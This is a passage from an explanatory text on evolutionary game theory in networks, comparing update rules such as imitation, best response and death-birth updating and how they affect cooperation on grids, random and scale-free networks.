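The simplest rule that uses every neighbour's payoff is unconditional imitation, or "imitate the best", which is the rule in Nowak and May's model. The player compares its own payoff with those of all its neighbours and adopts the action of whoever earned most:

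aᵢ(t + 1) = aⱼ(t), where j has the highest payoff among i and its neighbours in round t

Hana earned the most, so Gil keeps cooperating. This rule has no randomness, so a small change can reverse the outcome. If one more of Hana's neighbours had defected, even one Gil has never met, she would have earned 6, and Gil would have copied Jo and defected.

Imitators can only switch to actions that a neighbour uses. If all of Gil's neighbours cooperated, he would earn 16 and have no defector to copy, so he would never discover that defecting earns 20. For the same reason, cooperation cannot return to a network of imitators once everyone defects, unless the modeller adds random experiments. Game theorists call such rules non-innovative. Aspiration rules are innovative, because a dissatisfied player can switch to an action that no neighbour uses.

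### Myopic best response

A player who uses myopic best response works out what each available action would have earned against the neighbours' last actions, and chooses the best:

aᵢ(t + 1) = the action a that maximises uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ(t))

Gil would have earned 6 by cooperating and 10 by defecting, so he defects. To work this out, he needs to know what his neighbours did and his own payoff table, but not what anyone earned. An imitator needs to know what the neighbours earned, but can copy them without understanding the game.

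Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, call best response the next step of sophistication after imitation. Szabó and Fáth (2007) explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that it requires more of the player, who has to know every option, including those that nobody nearby is using, and that this may be unrealistic in complicated situations.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a best responder defects whatever the neighbours do. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, studies a game where the neighbours' actions do matter. Each pair of neighbours has a shared job to do. In one of Takesue's examples, the job is worth 2.6 to each of them and costs 2 in total. Two cooperators split the cost, and a lone cooperator pays all of it. Each player can also choose to get the same benefit alone, at a cost of 1.8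 per neighbour. A player with four neighbours faces these payoffs:

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperate | Defect | Go it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 3.2 |

A best responder with no cooperating neighbours acts alone, even if nobody nearby has ever done so. It cooperates if it has one cooperating neighbour and defects if it has two or more.

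Takesue uses a noisy version of best response, the logit rule, in which the probability of choosing action a is

exp(βU_a) / (the sum of exp(βU) over all available actions)

where U_a is what action a would earn against the neighbours' current actions. Gil defects with a probability of 98% if β = 1 and 60% if β = 0.1. Szabó and Fáth give several interpretations of the noise. The player may make mistakes, or it may be expensive to find out exactly what each action would earn. The players may even be rational and have preferences that the modeller can't observe. The same formula can therefore describe a player with limited abilities or one who chooses perfectly.

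### One player under every rule

| Rule | What Gil needs to know about the last round | Chance that he defects next |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration (strict, target 5) | His own payoff | 0% |
| Aspiration (strict, target 8) | His own payoff | 100% |
| Fermi (β = 1) | His own payoff, and one neighbour's payoff and action | 31% |
| Replicator | His own payoff, and one neighbour's payoff and action | 4% |
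| Death-birth (w = 0.01) | Every neighbour's payoff and action | 49.8% |
| Unconditional imitation | His own payoff, and every neighbour's payoff and action | 0% |
| Myopic best response | Every neighbour's action | 100% |

Changing only the modeller's choice of rule moves Gil from certain cooperation to certain defection. These figures are for a single round and don't predict how much cooperation will last, because everyone revises many times. For example, the replicator rule's low figure is partly due to dividing by 24, which also makes defectors slow to start cooperating.

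### What all the rules leave out

The first omission is memory. Under every rule in the table, Gil responds the same way whether Jo has defected once or twenty times in a row. Szabó and Fáth mention an older rule, fictitious play, in which a player chooses the best response to how often the others have used each action. Most network models use only the last round.

Players who follow these rules also don't look ahead. If Gil defects, he earns 4 more in the next round as long as his neighbours don't change, but Hana's payoff falls from 11 to 6. Players who copy high earners are then less likely to copy her. If Hana and Ivo stopped cooperating, Gil would earn 0 by defecting, compared with the 6 he earns now. A best responder ignores these effects, which is why game theorists call the rule myopic.

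The players also do not form beliefs about how others reason. A best responder acts as if the neighbours will repeat their last actions, although the neighbours are revising too. Suppose two players both start by defecting in a game where it is best to do the opposite of the other. If they revise at the same time, both switch to cooperating, then both switch back, and so on forever. A player who expected the other to reason in the same way would notice this problem, but a best responder does not. To prevent the cycle, Roca and colleagues let each best responder revise only some of the time, with a probability of 0.1 per round in most of their simulations.

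Finally, the players treat all their neighbours alike. Gil can't cooperate with Hana while defecting against Jo, so any punishment of Jo also falls on Hana and Ivo. If he could choose separately for each neighbour, he would have 16 combinations of actions instead of two. He could also play tit-for-tat with each of them, cooperating at first and then copying that neighbour's last move. Szabó and Tőke ruled out such strategies so that each player would always be in one of two states, like the atoms in a standard model of magnets. A later section covers players with some memory but limited computing power, such as finite automata.

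### Which fields use which rules

Biologists often use death-birth updating because they interpret payoffs as reproductive success. Interpreted this way, the rule isn't a theory of limited reasoning, since bacteria can compete for an empty place without deciding anything. But Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) point out in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* that natural populations don't alternate strictly between one death and one birth, and that modellers impose this order to make the mathematics manageable. Weak selection also simplifies the mathematics by making complicated functions of the payoffs approximately linear, and Zhou and colleagues think it may be the only way so far to get exact results for networks where people have different numbers of neighbours.

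Physicists like the Fermi rule because it lets them use methods from their own field. Szabó and Tőke chose it for this reason rather than to describe how people decide. They say it makes the model more convenient for one such method, which estimates how often each pattern of cooperators and defectors appears in small groups of neighbouring players.

Economists generally prefer best response because it keeps their usual assumption that people choose the action with the highest payoff, and drops only the assumption of foresight. According to Roca and colleagues, physicists use it less because it is harder to analyse. When two actions are equally good, a best responder could choose either, so the equation for a large population does not give a single rate of change.

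Imitation remains the most widely studied kind of rule on networks, according to Takesue. Its popularity isn't evidence that people behave this way. *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks* (2012) uses four imitation rules in its simulations but warns that many laboratory experiments have made it "far from clear" whether such rules represent how people decide.

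## How imitation produces cooperation on a network

In a well-mixed population, players who copy higher earners end up defecting, so imitation alone doesn't favour cooperation. Suppose a share x of a large population cooperates and each player meets four others at random, with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator earns 12x − 4 on average and a defector earns 12x, so x falls toward zero. The population's average payoff also falls, from 7.2 at 90% cooperation to 0.8 at 10%.

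On a network, players copy their neighbours, so neighbours come to resemble each other and cooperators end up with more cooperating neighbours than defectors have. Researchers call the cooperation that survives this way network reciprocity.

If a cooperator has i cooperating neighbours and a defector has a smaller number j, the cooperator earns more when ib − kc is greater than jb, that is, when

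b/c > k/(i − j)

Much of the theory consists of working out how large i − j is for the players whose payoffs an imitator compares.

### Blocks of cooperators on a grid

The best-known demonstration is Nowak and May's 1992 model. Its players fill a square grid, and each plays with the eight players around it. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns nothing and the defector earns T, the "temptation" payoff, which is more than 1. All players then imitate the best earner in their neighborhood at the same time, so only the starting arrangement is random.

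The textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces the model with T = 1.85 and 90% of players initially cooperating. Clusters of cooperators and defectors grow, collide and break apart, but the share of cooperators stays close to 32% for most starting arrangements. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, that share would fall to zero.

A smaller example with the usual b and c shows how cooperators manage this. Suppose each player on a grid has four neighbours and c = 1. A lone cooperator earns −4 and its neighbours earn b, so it switches to defecting at once. In a square of four cooperators, each has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b − 4, while each of the eight defectors bordering the square has one and earns b. The cooperators earn more than these defectors if b is greater than 4.

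If b = 5, the cooperators earn 6 and the eight bordering defectors earn 5. The defectors all copy the cooperators, and the block grows from 4 players to 12, then 20, then 32. If b = 3, the cooperators earn 2 and the bordering defectors earn 3, so the block disappears after one round.

The defectors who switch are not choosing a best response. With b = 5, a bordering defector who switched alone would earn 1 instead of 5. The defectors who do switch earn 6 in the next round only because the defector beside each of them switched at the same time.

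Whether cooperators or defectors advance also depends on the shape of the border between them. In Nowak (2006), *Evolutionary Dynamics*, players on the eight-neighbour grid face the same payoffs as in the 1992 model, except for a tiny reward when two defectors meet. A cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3T. Cooperators therefore advance along straight borders if T is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. No cooperator can earn more than 8, so defectors advance at corners if T is above 8/5.

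Between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators spread along straight lines and defectors spread at corners. The pattern keeps changing, but about 30% of players cooperate for most starting arrangements. Cooperators dominate below this range and defectors dominate above it, although some clusters of cooperators can survive. In both cases, the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting arrangement.

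T = 1.85 falls outside this range, but the players in the 1992 model also played against themselves, which gave every cooperator an extra payoff of 1 and every defector nothing. With these payoffs included, the same comparisons put the range between 9/5 and 2.

These payoffs favour cooperators more than the version with b and c does, because a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector. EvoLudo, an online collection of tutorials on evolutionary games, gives T < S + 5/3 as a rough condition for clusters of cooperators to survive when a cooperator gets S instead of zero from meeting a defector. With b and c, this becomes b > 4c, because a cooperator on a straight border earns 5b − 8c and the defector opposite earns 3b. Randomness in the rule or the grid tends to further shrink the range of payoffs in which clusters survive. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) calls the range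 in which a grid helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma "small but important".

### The rule b/c > k

The grid results depend on borders and starting arrangements that are hard to describe in general. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives a much simpler condition for players who follow death-birth updating. It defines fitness as 1 − w + wπ instead of 1 + wπ, which makes little difference when the intensity of selection, w, is small.

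The model starts with one cooperator in a random position among N − 1 defectors and runs until everyone takes the same action. If payoffs had no effect, cooperation would take over with probability 1/N, since each player's action would be equally likely to spread to everyone. Selection favours cooperation if the probability of taking over is higher than 1/N for a lone cooperator and lower than 1/N for a lone defector among cooperators.

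The simplest network to analyse is a ring, where each player has two neighbours. The descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken stretch, so only the ends of that stretch matter. The payoffs near each end are as follows.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | With b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one place inside the border | 2 | 2b − 2c | 8 |
| Cooperator at the border | 1 | b − 2c | 3 |
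| Defector at the border | 1 | b | 5 |
| Defector one place beyond the border | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The border moves only when one of the two players beside it dies. If the border defector dies, the border cooperator (payoff 3) and the defector one place beyond (payoff 0) compete for its place. If the border cooperator dies, the cooperator one place inside (payoff 8) competes with the border defector (payoff 5). The cooperator's payoff is higher by b − 2c in both cases, so the stretch of cooperators tends to grow if b/c > 2. With weak selection, the cooperator wins either contest with probability of about ½ + w(b − 2c)/4.

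When each player has more than two neighbours, the cooperators' descendants break into scattered clusters, so Ohtsuki and colleagues had to use an approximation. They compare a cooperator and a defector competing for the same empty place. Both had the dead player as a neighbour, so whatever it did affected their payoffs equally. Let q(C|C) be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q(C|D) the chance that a given neighbour of a defector cooperates. Leaving out any benefit from the dead player, the cooperator's average payoff is b(k − 1)q(C|C) − kc and the defector's is b(k − 1)q(C|D).

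The difference depends on how strongly cooperators cluster. Under weak selection, payoffs hardly affect who replaces whom, so we can work out the clustering as if they had no effect:

- When a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector, it has a cooperating neighbour for certain, namely its parent. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|D), because they were neighbours of a defector. The network gains 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) links between cooperators on average.
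- When a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, the parent is a defector, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|C). The network loses (k − 1)q(C|C) such links on average.

Without selection, the two kinds of replacement are equally common. The clustering is therefore steady when the gain equals the loss, which means that

(k − 1)(q(C|C) − q(C|D)) = 1

Leaving out the contested place, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has. The extra neighbour comes from the link between parent and offspring. The cooperator's payoff is then higher by b − kc, which is positive if

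b/c > k

With four neighbours and c = 1, b must be greater than 4. This is the same condition as for the square of four cooperators, where each cooperator also had one more cooperating neighbour than the defectors at the border. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their rule to Hamilton's rule, which says that selection can favour helping a relative if b/c is greater than 1/r, where r measures how closely related the two are. In their rule, 1/k takes the place of r.

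### What the rule predicts and what it assumes

When selection favours cooperation in this sense, a lone cooperator is still very unlikely to succeed. For a large population, the approximation of Ohtsuki and colleagues gives the probability that it takes over as roughly

1/N + (w/2)(b − kc)

With 500 players, four neighbours each, w = 0.001, b = 5 and c = 1, a lone cooperator among defectors has a 0.25% chance of taking over the population, compared with 0.2% if payoffs had no effect. A lone defector among cooperators has a 0.15% chance. If players very occasionally switched strategy at random, the whole population would therefore cooperate about 62% of the time and defect for nearly all the rest. This is well short of the near-universal cooperation that the phrase "cooperation evolves" may suggest.

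The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- Selection is weak. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify this by saying that many things affect an individual's success and the game is only one of them.
- The population is much larger than k, and everyone has exactly k neighbours.
- A player's neighbours influence each other only through that player. This is exact only on networks without loops, and the method that relies on it is called pair approximation.
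- The network never changes, and players copy the same neighbours they play with.
- Each player always cooperates or always defects, toward all neighbours alike, and its payoffs from them add up.
- Players change one at a time, by death-birth updating, and nobody switches at random while an action is spreading.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with a million simulations per setting, using 100 or 500 players and w = 0.01. They used rings, grids and random networks, including some with varying degrees, where k was the average degree. The results agreed well with the rule, but b/c usually had to be somewhat above k, especially when the network was small, had many links or had very unequal degrees.

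### Why the order of birth and death matters

Under birth-death updating, a player first reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The rest of the model is the same, but selection never favours cooperation. On the ring, the border moves only when one of the two border players reproduces across it. With the payoffs in the table, the border cooperator earns 3 and the border defector earns 5, and the difference is 2c whatever the value of b.

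The same happens with more neighbours. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, a cooperator still has on average one more cooperator than a defector does. But the two rivals are now neighbours themselves, so the defector earns b from the cooperator and gives nothing back, which cancels the advantage. Both therefore receive the same benefit on average, but only the cooperator pays kc.

In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved that birth-death updating never favours cooperation when every agent has the same number of neighbours and selection is weak, however many cooperators there are at the start and wherever they are placed.

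The order of events is not the whole explanation, because payoffs can affect either who reproduces or who dies. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) compares all four combinations:

| What happens first | What happens second | Can weak selection favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| A random player dies | Neighbours compete to reproduce | Yes |
| A random player reproduces | Neighbours compete to survive | Yes, under the same condition |
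| Successful players are more likely to reproduce | A random neighbour dies | No |
| Unsuccessful players are more likely to die | A random neighbour reproduces | No |

Cooperation can succeed only if payoffs affect the second step, where the rivals share a neighbour but are not neighbours themselves.

A more natural rule for people who copy each other also counts the player's own payoff. In the imitation rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues study, a random player keeps its action or adopts a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness. Selection then favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k + 2. On the ring, a border defector who reconsiders now compares the border cooperator's 3 and the other defector's 0 with its own 5, so it is less likely to switch. Defectors at a border earn more than the cooperators there, so counting a player's own payoff helps defectors. The cooperators still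 advance slightly in this example because b/c is 5, which is above the ring's threshold of 4.

### Networks with hubs

On real social networks, some people have many more links than others. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks, in which most players have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. They found that cooperation dominated over the whole range of payoffs they tried, according to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*

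Hubs matter because payoffs add up over neighbours. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and half of everyone's neighbours cooperate. A defector with four neighbours earns 6, while a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours earns 10, so a neighbour that compares the two will tend to copy the hub. A defecting hub would earn 30, but its payoff falls as neighbours copy it and stop cooperating, reaching 0 if they all defect. A cooperating hub's payoff rises as neighbours copy it, reaching 40 if they all cooperate. Cooperating hubs therefore tend to keep cooperating once their neighbours have copied them.

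*Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) extended the simulations to payoffs in which meeting a defector can hurt a cooperator. The networks had 10,000 players, and the payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Cooperation survived for more values of T and S when degrees were more unequal. It did best on Barabási–Albert networks, in which new players prefer to link to players who already have many links. The oldest players become hubs linked to each other, so cooperating hubs can support one another. Randomizing the links while keeping each player's degree the same made cooperation survive for fewer values of T and S.

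Santos and colleagues also found that the loss from meeting a defector threatened cooperation more than the temptation to defect did. This matters for the prisoner's dilemma with b and c, where the loss and the temptation are always equal. On the same scale, b = 3 and c = 1 give T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, so the loss and the temptation are both 0.5. The strongest claims that hubs promote cooperation come from games where S is zero or positive.

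According to *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012), cooperators and defectors tend to coexist when everyone has a similar degree, even though each pair of players faces a prisoner's dilemma. When degrees are very unequal, the population behaves as if it were playing a coordination game, in which an action does better when more players use it. Whether hubs help cooperation spread depends heavily on the update rule, which the next section covers. BIFI's *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* tests this idea with 1,229 people.

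### Thresholds for any network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact threshold for death-birth updating under weak selection on any network, even if players have different numbers of neighbours. Links can also differ in strength, so that players interact more with neighbours they have stronger links to and are more likely to copy them.

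Their method traces actions backward in time. Each player got its action from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on, so a player's ancestry is a random walk on the network. If two players' ancestries meet, both have copied the same ancestor and act alike. Let tₙ be the average time for two such walks to meet when they start at opposite ends of a random path of n steps. The larger tₙ is, the more time players n steps apart spend acting differently.

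Under death-birth updating, players who are two steps apart compete for the place between them. A cooperator always pays c and receives b whenever a neighbour, one step away, cooperates. Its rival two steps away cooperates less of the time, so it pays c less often. But the rival's own neighbours are three steps from the cooperator, so they tend to cooperate less than the cooperator's neighbours do. Selection favours cooperation if the extra benefits outweigh the extra costs, that is, if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. The threshold is

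(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

If t₃ is not greater than t₁, no benefit is large enough.

When all links are equally strong and everyone has k neighbours, the formula simplifies to (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). For k = 4, the threshold is 4.26 with 100 players and 4.05 with 500, and it approaches 4 as the population grows. For k = 10, it is 12.25 with 100 players and about 10.4 with 500. This explains why cooperation in the simulations of Ohtsuki and colleagues required b/c to be somewhat above k, and why the gap was larger for small networks with many links per player. If k is at least half of N, the network is too much like a well-mixed population for cooperation to succeed.

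Small changes to a network can have a large effect on cooperation. In a star, every step goes from the hub to an outer player or back, so paths of one step and three steps both connect the hub to an outer player. This makes t₁ equal to t₃, and selection never favours cooperation. Joining the hubs of two large stars brings the threshold down to 2.5. Linking the hubs of many large stars all to each other brings it close to 1.5, which is below the average degree of about 2.

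Such networks seem to be unusual. Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players with equally strong links. Selection could favour cooperation on 71% of them, but the threshold was always greater than the average degree. Networks with more links per player were generally less favourable to cooperation, although thresholds varied a lot between networks with the same average degree.

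These results rest on different assumptions from those on hubs, so the two need not conflict. For their main result, Allen and colleagues average a player's payoffs over its neighbours instead of adding them up, so a hub doesn't earn more just by having more links. They also assume weak selection, whereas a hub's large payoff in the simulations could strongly affect who copied whom. They also show how to calculate the threshold when payoffs are added up.

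Cooperation does best when players have a few strong ties. Suppose everyone in a very large network has one close partner and ten other neighbours, and the link with the partner is ten times as strong as each of the others. The threshold is then about 3.6, compared with 11 if all the links were equally strong. A network in which people have hundreds of acquaintances may therefore support cooperation, if they mostly interact with and copy a few people.

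*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two networks of 50 players with unequal degrees and concludes that the threshold doesn't fully measure how well a network supports cooperation. The threshold gives the b/c ratio at which selection starts to favour cooperation, but not how much more likely cooperators are to take over above that ratio. Researchers still use random walks to find thresholds, including in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), where the game can change over time.

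Allen and colleagues' formula is quick to compute, and it remained accurate in their simulations when cooperating reduced fitness by as much as 2.5%. But earlier work they cite proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can work out for every network which action succeeds when selection is strong. Replacing rational players with imitators therefore doesn't by itself make network models easy to solve.

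## How the prediction changes when the rule changes

Small changes to an update rule can reverse a prediction. For example, weak selection can favour cooperation under death-birth updating but not under birth-death updating. Other details matter as much, including whether all players update at once, whose payoffs they see, and whether they copy each other at all.

### Revising together or one at a time

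In Nowak and May's 1992 model, all players revise at once. Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that most social settings have no common clock. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, in which a single defector starts at the centre of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. When everyone revised together, the defector's descendants spread in a changing, symmetrical pattern and both types survived. When players revised one at a time, everyone was defecting after about a hundred generations, and the same happened whenever at least one player started as a defector.

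A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why timing matters. In the 1992 model, a cooperator on the border earns 6, including 1 from playing against itself. If T, the payoff a defector gets from a cooperator, is 1.85, the defector opposite earns 5.55. When all the border defectors revise together, they start to cooperate and the border moves toward the defectors.

If only one of the defectors in the row revises, it becomes a lone cooperator. The defectors beside it now have four cooperating neighbours and earn 7.4. The highest-earning cooperators it can see earn 7, so it will defect again at its next turn. Defectors can still spread at corners, where a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 9.25 and no cooperator can earn more than 9. Cooperators therefore lose sites they cannot regain.

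In a 1994 reply, Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May reported that their main results held when players revised in continuous time, when players stood at random positions in two or three dimensions, and when the highest earner was likely instead of certain to be copied.

The textbook chapter by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), *Robustness and fragility*, shows that the answer depends on T. The chapter starts from the 32% cooperation that the model gives with T = 1.85 and changes one assumption at a time:

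| Change | Effect on cooperation when T = 1.85 |
|---|---|
| Players revise one at a time | Disappears |
| Players no longer play against themselves | Disappears, except for some small clusters if nearly everyone cooperates at first |
| Two defectors earn 0.1 each instead of 0 | Disappears, with the same exception |
| Players choose at random 4% of the time | Falls to about 15% |
| Players choose at random 5% of the time | Falls to about 3%, nearly all of it due to the random choices |

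With T = 1.3, cooperation survives all of these changes together, including the 5% of random choices. Starting from 25% cooperators, more than half of the players cooperate in the long run. This happens because, without self-play, the defectors beside a lone new cooperator earn 5.6, while the cooperators behind it earn 6. Those defectors therefore tend to start cooperating instead of leading the new cooperator to defect again.

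### Three dilemmas and several rules

Tests like these cover only a few games. Roca and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in their 2008 study. They fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. They then varied T and S, where S is what a cooperator gets from meeting a defector. This produces three kinds of dilemma:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0, so defecting always pays more.
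- In a stag hunt, T is below 1 and S is below 0. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and a hunter who tries alone would have done better to chase hares. Each does best by doing the same as the other.
- In a snowdrift game, T is above 1 and S is above 0. Two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck. Each does best by doing the opposite of the other.

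In stag hunts and snowdrift games, cooperating and defecting pay equally well when a share x* of the people a player meets cooperate, where

x* = S/(S + T − 1)

When imitators in a well-mixed population play a stag hunt, they all end up cooperating if the share of cooperators starts above x*, and all defecting if it starts below x*. In a snowdrift game, the share of cooperators settles at x* from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors.

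Roca and colleagues simulated 1,681 combinations of T and S, with 100 runs of 10,000 players for each. They placed the players on grids where each had four, six or eight neighbours, and on random networks where each had the same number of neighbours as on the grid. Comparing the two shows whether an effect comes from the grid's layout or from having few neighbours.

The table compares cooperation on the eight-neighbour grid with cooperation in a well-mixed population when half the players cooperated at the start. The last row comes from their separate study of best response.

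| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Almost no change | Much more | Less |
| Death-birth, with the player's own payoff included | Almost no change | Somewhat more | Little change |
| Fermi with weak selection | Almost no change | Slightly more for some payoffs, slightly less for others | Slightly more for some payoffs, slightly less for others |
| Unconditional imitation | Clearly more | Almost full cooperation | Clearly more |
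| Myopic best response | No change | Almost no change | More for some payoffs, less for others |

When selection was strong, the stag hunt was the only dilemma in which the grid helped cooperation under every imitation rule. Weak selection made the grid's effects smaller and removed the contrast between stag hunts and snowdrift games, because in both the grid helped for some payoffs and hurt for others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the grid made a marked difference only if players always copied the best earner. Hauert had reported in 2002 that the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma hardly depended on the rule. Roca and colleagues objected that he ran his simulations for only 48 rounds, when the slower, random rules need well over a thousand to settle on that grid.

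The table does not contradict the rule b/c > k. On this scale, T = b/(b − c), so under the rule, selection favours cooperation among players with eight neighbours only if T is below about 1.14. Most of the prisoner's dilemmas that Roca and colleagues simulated are much less favourable to cooperation. The b/c > k rule also assumes death-birth updating, whereas a player who follows the replicator rule compares itself with one neighbour.

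Timing mattered less than the rule. When Roca and colleagues repeated their simulations with players revising one at a time, the replicator rule gave nearly the same results. Under unconditional imitation, the results differed mainly in snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this region, so the 1993 objection was correct but applies to a small set of games.

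### Why the grid helps in one game and hurts in another

Roca and colleagues attribute the difference between stag hunts and snowdrift games to the share of cooperators around each player, which on a grid can be higher than in the whole population.

In one of their stag hunts, T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, so x* is 65%. A well-mixed population that starts with half its members cooperating ends up defecting. On the eight-neighbour grid, some players have six or more cooperating neighbours by chance. Cooperators in those places earn more than the defectors nearby, who copy them, and cooperation spreads to the whole grid.

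In a snowdrift game, the same clustering of cooperators reduces cooperation. The balance between cooperating and defecting depends on a player's neighbors, so the share of cooperators among neighbors settles at x*. If cooperators cluster, their share of the whole population must then be lower than x*. Clustered cooperators also raise the payoffs of nearby defectors more than their own, which breaks up the clusters.

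This effect requires a network in which a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, a property called clustering. In such a network, someone who starts to copy a cooperator usually has other cooperators nearby. On the four-neighbour grid, none of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, and the results hardly differed from those on random networks. On the grids with six and eight neighbours, about 40% of the pairs of a player's neighbours are linked, and the results differed greatly from those on random networks. Randomly moving 1% of the links, which creates shortcuts across the grid but keeps most of the clustering, hardly changed the results.

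Some earlier studies disagreed about whether clustering matters. According to Roca and colleagues, they disagreed because one team used four neighbours and others used eight.

### What is special about copying the best earner

Unconditional imitation helps cooperators because it involves no chance, so a whole border can advance together. With eight neighbours, cooperators advance along a straight border if b > 4c, as the previous section showed. On the grid with six neighbours, the condition is T − S < 2, or equivalently b > 3c. Both conditions are easier to meet than b/c > k. Unlike under the replicator rule, they also hardly depend on the initial share of cooperators, because one small block of cooperators is enough to take over.

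*Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) tested how much of this depends on the grid by comparing the eight-neighbour grid with a random network in which everyone also had eight neighbours. It used 10,000 players and 1,000 runs for each value of T. S was 0, the mildest case for cooperators, and players did not play against themselves.

| T | Share cooperating on the grid | Share cooperating on the random network |
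|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | High | About 92% |
| 1.45 | High | About 19% |
| 1.60 | About 43% | Around 0.1% |
| 1.65 | About 21% | Around 0.1% |
| 1.67 | About 0.02% | Around 0.1% |

The few cooperators who remain at high T survive because they form particular shapes, which on the grid are rectangles of at least 3 × 3 players. The cooperator in the middle of a 3 × 3 block earns 8, and the best-placed defector outside it earns 3T. The other players in the block can see the middle player, so they keep cooperating as long as T is below 8/3. A defector outside the block can see a cooperator who earns 5, so the block grows if T is below 5/3 and otherwise stays as it is.

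On the random network, the survivors are mostly stars of one cooperator and its eight cooperating neighbours. The central player earns 8, so the other eight keep copying it. Each of them earns only 1, too little to attract the defectors beyond them. The star therefore neither grows nor shrinks.

These shapes rarely form from a random start. At T = 1.67, about two in 10,000 players on the grid cooperated on average, so most runs must have ended with no cooperators.

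### Why best responders barely notice the network

Roca and colleagues (2009) had players revise their strategies by myopic best response instead of imitation. They tested grids, random networks, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few shortcuts) and scale-free networks with hubs. When half the players started as cooperators, the long-run results on all these networks were almost the same as in a well-mixed population. Having players revise less often, or one at a time, did not change this.

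An imitator compares two people who have different neighbours, whereas a best responder compares its own two options against the same neighbours and ignores how well cooperators elsewhere are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, best responders therefore all defect on every network.

In the other two dilemmas, a best responder's choice depends only on whether the share of its neighbours who cooperate is above or below x*. With random starting strategies, that share is on average the same as in the whole population, so most players have the same reason to cooperate or defect as they would without the network.

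The network does affect stag hunts when the starting share is not one half. With T = 0.2 and S = −0.6, x* is about 43%. If a third of a well-mixed population cooperates at first, everyone ends up defecting. On a grid with eight neighbours, the outcome depends on the borders of the clusters that form early on. A defector on a straight border has three cooperating neighbours (37.5%) and keeps defecting, but a defector at a step in the border has four (50%) and switches to cooperating.

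Clusters of cooperators can therefore grow as long as their borders have steps, and in one run that Roca and colleagues show, they took over the whole grid. In other runs, all the borders became smooth and growth stopped, but this almost never happened on large grids. When a third of the players cooperated at the start, cooperation won in about twice as many stag hunts on grids as in a well-mixed population. When two thirds did, the grid reduced cooperation by a similar amount. Random and scale-free networks had the same kind of effect, but weaker.

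### The snowdrift disagreement

Two teams studied the same snowdrift games on the same grid and got opposite results. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule on an eight-neighbour grid. They set T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r measures how much a player gives up by cooperating. In a well-mixed population, a share 1 − r of players then cooperates. On the grid, cooperation was above this share when r was low and below it when r was medium or high. This was surprising because many researchers believed that a grid generally helps cooperation.

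A year later, Marko Sysi-Aho and co-authors changed only the rule, from the replicator rule to myopic best response. They found less cooperation than in a well-mixed population when r was low, and more when r was high. Roca and colleagues reran both models and reproduced both results.

The best-response result follows from each player having exactly eight neighbours. A best responder cooperates if fewer than 8(1 − r) of its neighbours cooperate. At r = 0.95 this threshold is 0.4, so a player cooperates only if none of its neighbours does. Once players have settled, no two cooperators are neighbours and every defector has a cooperator beside it, as with the buyers in the best-shot game. Since each cooperator has only eight neighbours, at least one player in nine (11%) must cooperate, compared with 5% in a well-mixed population.

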